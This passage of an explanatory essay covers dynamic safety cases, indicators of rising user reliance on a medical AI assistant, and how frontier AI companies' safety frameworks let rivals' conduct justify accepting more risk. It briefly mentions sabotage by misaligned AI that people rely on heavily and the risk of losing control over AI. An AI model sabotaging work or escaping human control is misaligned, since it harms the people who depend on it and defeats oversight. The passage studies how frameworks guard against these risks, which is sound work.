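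In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed applying this approach to advanced AI models. Their system links a case's claims to indicators and partly automates finding and revising the parts that new evidence affects. They demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. They emphasised that the initial argument still has to be right, particularly where the possible harm is severe, because monitoring might detect a catastrophe too late.

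*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, calls a similar practice "continuous recertification". One of its examples is SMIRK, an automotive system whose monitor checks for inputs unlike those it was designed for and can keep unreliable outputs from affecting the car. Such a monitor would not detect that the medical assistant's users had become less vigilant, because their questions and its answers might look the same as before.

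*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI that acts in the physical world, lists what developers should specify for each condition they monitor. Its list also suits the checking assumption:

| Item | For the medical assistant, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Users act on at most 10% of dangerously wrong answers without checking |
| Signal and how often to update it | A planted-error study every three months, and app records every week |
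| Threshold | Review above 10%, restrict above 15% |
| Response and deadline | Start a review within a week, or stop answering questions about doses within a day |
| Authority | A safety officer who does not answer to the product team |

The threshold is 15% because 15% of 2% is 3 in 1,000. The study has to be large enough to distinguish 10% from 15%. If 10 of 100 participants act on a planted error without checking, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true figure could be above 15%. With 900 participants, the margin is about 2 points.

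**Indicators of rising reliance** are harder to choose than indicators of model accuracy, and there seems to be little published guidance on them. These are some that the company could use:

| Indicator | Sign of rising reliance | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Users open fewer of the sources under each answer | The app now quotes the relevant passage |
| Follow-up questions | Fewer users ask the assistant to confirm an answer | Answers have become clearer |
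| Type of question | More users ask about their own doses | More people with chronic illnesses have joined |
| Surveys | Fewer users say they asked a pharmacist before acting | Users have forgotten, or ask less risky questions |
| Planted errors | More participants act on a wrong answer | The planted errors are harder to notice |

App records are inexpensive and quick to collect, but they miss offline checks, such as a call to a pharmacist. The company should follow the same users over time, because new users may check less from the start than earlier users did. Planted errors measure u most directly, but the company can't ethically give dangerous answers to ordinary users. It would need volunteers in a simulation, who might check more than usual because they know they are being watched. Incident reports can only supplement these methods, because they arrive after the harm.

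**Versioned claims** state which system and period they cover. Claim 2 might read: "For version 1, from January to June 2027, users act on at most 10% of dangerously wrong answers without checking." It would lapse at the start of July, or earlier if a new version appeared or an indicator crossed its threshold. The company would keep the old claim and its evidence on file so that an investigator could later see what the company believed when it released each version.

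When version 2 is ready, the company has to decide which claims in its safety case still apply. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, calls this "assurance renewal" and warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. Doctors can measure version 2's error rate before release by grading its answers, but nobody can measure how it affects how often users check those answers until users have had time to learn that it is more accurate.

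The company could give version 2 to a random tenth of its users for three months and compare their checking with everyone else's. But three months might be too short for habits to change, and companies often replace their models within that time. A safer argument would assume nobody checks, which would require an error rate below 0.3%. If the company could not achieve that on every question, it could refuse the most dangerous ones or send them to a pharmacist, though this would make the product less useful.

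The large AI companies' frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they are not designed for everyday medical errors. But reliance does affect one of the risks they cover. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI applies to systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, among other conditions. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if people came to depend on it more and gave it more access. By contrast, Google reassesses a later version's critical capabilities if it has meaningfully new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company thinks this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google also monitors models after release and may update a safety case as a result, which could reveal a change in how people use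 them.

### Clauses that take account of rivals

A company that finds its safety case no longer holds can improve its safeguards or accept more risk. Several companies have written down circumstances in which a rival's conduct could justify accepting more risk. They rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, as distinct from absolute risk, which is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or by implication.

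OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm in absolute terms, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

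Google's clause is one of several factors in deciding whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Its list of factors for misaligned models omits this one, though the company may still compare its protection against model theft with what rivals provide.

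Anthropic has changed its position most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 the company separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk.

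If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their protection, and to delaying its own models until it does. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead.

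### Whether safety thresholds should move

The case for comparing models with their rivals is strongest when one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one chatbot, a second that offers the same help may add little risk. Williams and colleagues object that even then, this is true only if the terrorist knows about the first chatbot, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both.

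The comparison works badly for ordinary accidents, because every additional user can suffer harm. Suppose a rival's medical assistant and the company's own each give a million answers a day, and 4 in 1,000 of the rival's answers lead to harm, compared with 2 in 1,000 of the company's. Together they harm 6,000 people a day. If the company weakens its safeguards to match the rival's, the total rises to 8,000. OpenAI's conditions would presumably forbid this change, since it increases the overall harm and leaves the company no more protective than its rival. The comparison also works badly for loss of control over AI because, as Williams and colleagues point out, two models that each have a 1% chance of causing it could together pose roughly twice the danger of one.

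People who favour absolute thresholds also argue that movable ones let the least responsible company set the standard. Williams and colleagues compare this to an aviation company asking to lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. Small increases in risk can also compound. Ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 5%, which might seem negligible, together raise it by 63%.

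Anthropic replies that a company cannot keep the world safe by being the only one to stop. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because an aviation regulator can ground competitors' planes too. But this reasoning depends on Anthropic judging correctly that its rivals are less careful and that its own presence helps. It has a commercial interest in both conclusions, and it can't see all of its rivals' safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen.

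Another argument for movable thresholds is that a fixed one may be wrong, as the original outage limit for American air traffic control was. Anthropic also found that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid", since nobody yet knows which controls will work best. But a company can deal with both problems without looking at its rivals. It can change the controls while keeping the limit on harm, and revise the limit only when it learns something new about the danger. The medical assistant's developer would have good reason to change how it counts errors if it learned that some were harmless, but not if it only learned that a rival's assistant was worse.

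Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because there is little data on catastrophes. This is a good reason to measure marginal risk, but developers do not have to compare a model with its latest rival. Google measures how much a model helps an attacker relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. These baselines are fixed, so they do not rise when another company releases a dangerous model. The companies use them to define some dangerous capabilities, though they may consider rivals when deciding how much protection is enough.

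A fixed threshold can also become too lenient. If most medical assistants improved until they harmed only 1 person per 10,000 answers, a limit of 3 per 1,000 would still allow a product that no informed patient should choose. GAMAB, the French railway rule, avoids this problem but can keep out useful systems. Anthropic's policy is less strict than GAMAB. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, but it won't necessarily delay a release.

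Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies can also raise standards by competing for employees and customers who care about safety. Even so, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. If the law set the minimum, a company could no longer use a careless domestic rival to justify lowering its own safeguards. It could still use a careless foreign rival, so Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.
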